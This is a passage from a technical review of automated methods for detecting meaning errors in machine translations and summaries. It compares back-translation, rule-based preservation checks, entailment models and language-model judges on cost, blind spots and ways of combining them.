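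Before training, 87% of the errors other than dropped conditions were visible in the back-translations, compared with 67% afterwards. For weakened obligations, the share fell from 94% to 30%. In one example, the Estonian text had been altered to say that used oil "should" be collected, but the trained model wrote "must", as in the original English. The model had learned how such manuals usually read and replaced the error with the expected wording. Oksanen compared a sample by eye and could see the weakened obligation in all nine back-translations from the untrained model and in none of the nine from the trained one.

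The usual quality scores moved in the opposite direction. COMET rose from 80.0 to 84.9 and chrF from 50.9 to 70.7, since both reward similarity to the original English. Anyone choosing a back-translator by these scores would have picked the one that hid more errors. Errors in numbers stayed visible more often, with the rate falling from 97% to 93%, but the rate for units fell from 100% to 88%. A preservation check should therefore compare the source directly with the translation, even though matching across two languages is harder than matching two English texts.

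### Critical errors in translation

Machine-translation researchers study a similar task called *critical error detection*, which means finding changes of meaning that could affect health, safety, money or legal rights. In a 2021 competition that *INVAR-Agri* describes, the best system for English to German had a Matthews correlation of 0.55 with human labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In another test, even a strong quality-estimation model, which scores a translation without a reference, missed removed negations and words replaced with their opposites. Similarly, a quality-estimation model in *SALTED* rarely gave low scores to translations with wrong units.

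These systems are five years old, and results from the trained checker in *INVAR-Agri* suggest that training on planted errors can remove much of the weakness. Back-translation can also work when the back-translator hasn't been trained on the documents it is checking. In a study with physicians that *INVAR-Agri* cites, back-translation was better than quality estimation at exposing a dangerous mistake in the instructions for a high-risk drug.

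### Cost, explanations and languages

| Method | Measured cost or speed | What a reviewer gets | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation check | Text matching alone can handle hundreds of outputs a second | The unmatched item | Number formats, name lists or a recogniser for the language |
| Entailment model | 3.9 outputs a second on a laptop; about 20 times the work if it splits long sources | A score for each sentence | Training data in the language |
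| Decision model | $0.05 per 1,000 claims (Jev) | A verdict and its probability | Access to the model |
| Language-model judge | $8.93 per 1,000 claims (GPT-6 Astra) | A verdict and, if asked, a reason | A model that knows the language |
| Question-answering check | 20 questions and answers per output | The question on which the texts differ | A model that knows the language |
| Semantic entropy | Several extra outputs | A measure of uncertainty | Repeated outputs from the writing model |
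| Probe | Almost no extra computation | A score for each token | A model's internals and labelled examples |

The speeds come from Faujdar and Kadvani, and the prices come from Do Rosario and Atef, who used short instructions and asked for a verdict without a reason. At those prices, checking 10,000 summaries of five claims each would cost about $2.40 with Jev and $450 with GPT-6 Astra. Both cost little compared with paying a person for the 333 hours the work would take at two minutes per summary, but long sources would raise both costs.

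When a preservation check reports "1,520; the source has 1,250", both numbers come directly from the texts. The trained checker in *INVAR-Agri* instead generates its explanations, and it quoted the right values in 69% to 91% of the number errors it flagged but in only 39% to 74% of the unit errors. A reviewer who looks for a misquoted value and can't find it may dismiss a correct alert.

Rules for digits carry over to new languages more easily than trained detectors do. The rule check found every planted number and unit error in all 24 languages tested, all of them European. The trained checker found between 47% and 92% of the unit errors, depending on the language, and its share in Greek was 29 percentage points lower than before training. Raha and colleagues found that their candidate judges disagreed more about Arabic and Japanese texts than about French ones, which suggests that judges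 are less reliable in Arabic and Japanese. None of these experiments covers a language with as little training text as Oriya, in which even finding the names is difficult.

Trained detectors can also react to harmless changes in wording. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025), consistency scores changed when researchers paraphrased or simplified summaries, although a separate test found few contradictions in the edited versions. A detector that replaces a preservation check therefore still needs to be tested on harmless edits.

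### Shared blind spots

A second method helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. A language-model judge may miss the errors that a language model makes, because both depend on what usually sounds right. Oksanen saw this with Clef, a decision model he tried as an alternative judge of the back-translations. Clef usually treated "must" and "should" as having the same meaning and agreed with his own reading of weakened obligations only 44% of the time, so it did not detect that the trained back-translator was hiding them.

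A rule that compares digits doesn't depend on plausibility, so its mistakes should differ from those of a trained detector or language-model judge. But some errors are difficult for every method. A preservation check can't detect events in the wrong order if all the names and dates are right. In *LongNovel*, GPT-5.2 found only 36% of such errors as a judge, and MiniCheck found none. Pronouns cause trouble for both extractors and question-answering checks. No method that compares an output with its source will catch a typo copied from that source.

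### Ways to combine methods

**Flagging an output if either method flags it** catches more errors but raises more false alarms. Răduță and colleagues argue that the chance of missing an error is the product of the chances that each method misses it. If two methods each find 90% of faulty outputs and their mistakes are independent, together they find 99%. If each also wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs, together they wrongly flag nearly 10%. When 2% of outputs are faulty, the share of flags that are correct falls from 27% with one method to 17% with both.

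The argument also depends on the judges being independent, and judges built on similar models may not be. The combination in *INVAR-Agri* worked instead because each method made up for the other's weaknesses. The rules found the numbers and units that the checker missed, while the checker found nearly all the changed words. Together they flagged only slightly more unmodified text than the checker alone.

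**Requiring two methods to agree** reduces false alarms but misses more errors. The system in *GauntletScore* counts a contradiction only if two of its models find one. Compared with its strictest model alone, it accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims and caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones, so overall accuracy barely changed. Agreement also doesn't prove that a flagged statement is wrong. In the audit of medical answers, 56% of the statements flagged in all four arms of the experiment were real fabrications, compared with 26% of those flagged in only one.

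Rejecting an output only when a preservation check and a detector both flag it would be a mistake for most errors. It would pass output C, where only the detector catches the swap, and the torque in newtons, which only the rule catches.

Do Rosario and Atef accepted Jev's verdict when its probability was high and sent the other claims to GPT-6 Astra. This cost $2.92 per 1,000 claims, about a third of the price of using GPT-6 Astra for everything, and balanced accuracy was almost the same (74.1%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-6 Astra alone). But Jev alone reached 73.3% for five cents per 1,000 claims, and the difference could be due to chance. The combination also accepted 19.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for GPT-6 Astra alone. Sending randomly chosen claims to GPT-6 Astra worked about as well, so Jev's confidence did not clearly identify the claims it was likely to get wrong.

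Another version sends only flagged outputs to the second method. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, uses Lynx, a trained detector that catches nearly all fabrications but whose flags are correct only 36% to 57% of the time. GPT-5 then reads each flagged answer and separates fabrications from omissions and refusals. This suits a first stage that misses little but raises many false alarms, because the second stage can remove false alarms but can't recover what the first missed. A preservation check could be the first stage for numbers, but it shouldn't be for whole outputs, because it wouldn't flag output C for the judge to read.

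Răduță and colleagues averaged their source-matching score with each judge's score, which made little difference. The AUC fell from 0.846 to 0.841 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.843 to 0.837 with GPT-5.4-mini. A measure that gives more weight to the riskiest outputs rose from 0.681 to 0.692 and from 0.694 to 0.705. Faujdar and Kadvani had more success combining entailment with similarity of meaning, using weights chosen on separate data. This raised the AUC on question answering to 0.873, from 0.821 for the best single method, but brought no clear gain on summaries. Averaging is also risky for a preservation check because a judge's high score can offset the low matching score caused by a wrong dose.

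**Each method should be used for the errors it detects best.** A preservation check can handle numbers, units and codes, while a detector or judge can look for swaps, negations and changed obligations. *INVAR-Agri* supports this division for planted errors, but *GauntletScore* shows a risk on real ones. The final stage of its method includes a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source and can override the models. On the benchmark's 29,320 claims, the rule caught 29 unsupported claims but also rejected 107 supported ones. The models had probably already caught the obvious number errors, leaving the rule with harder cases and numbers written differently in the claim and the source.

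A rule should override a detector only for item types where the operator has measured few false alarms, such as doses in a standard format. For other numbers, the system can show the judge or a reviewer the mismatch and the source passage. The judge then has to explain a specific difference, such as 1,520 against 1,250, that it might have missed in the full text.
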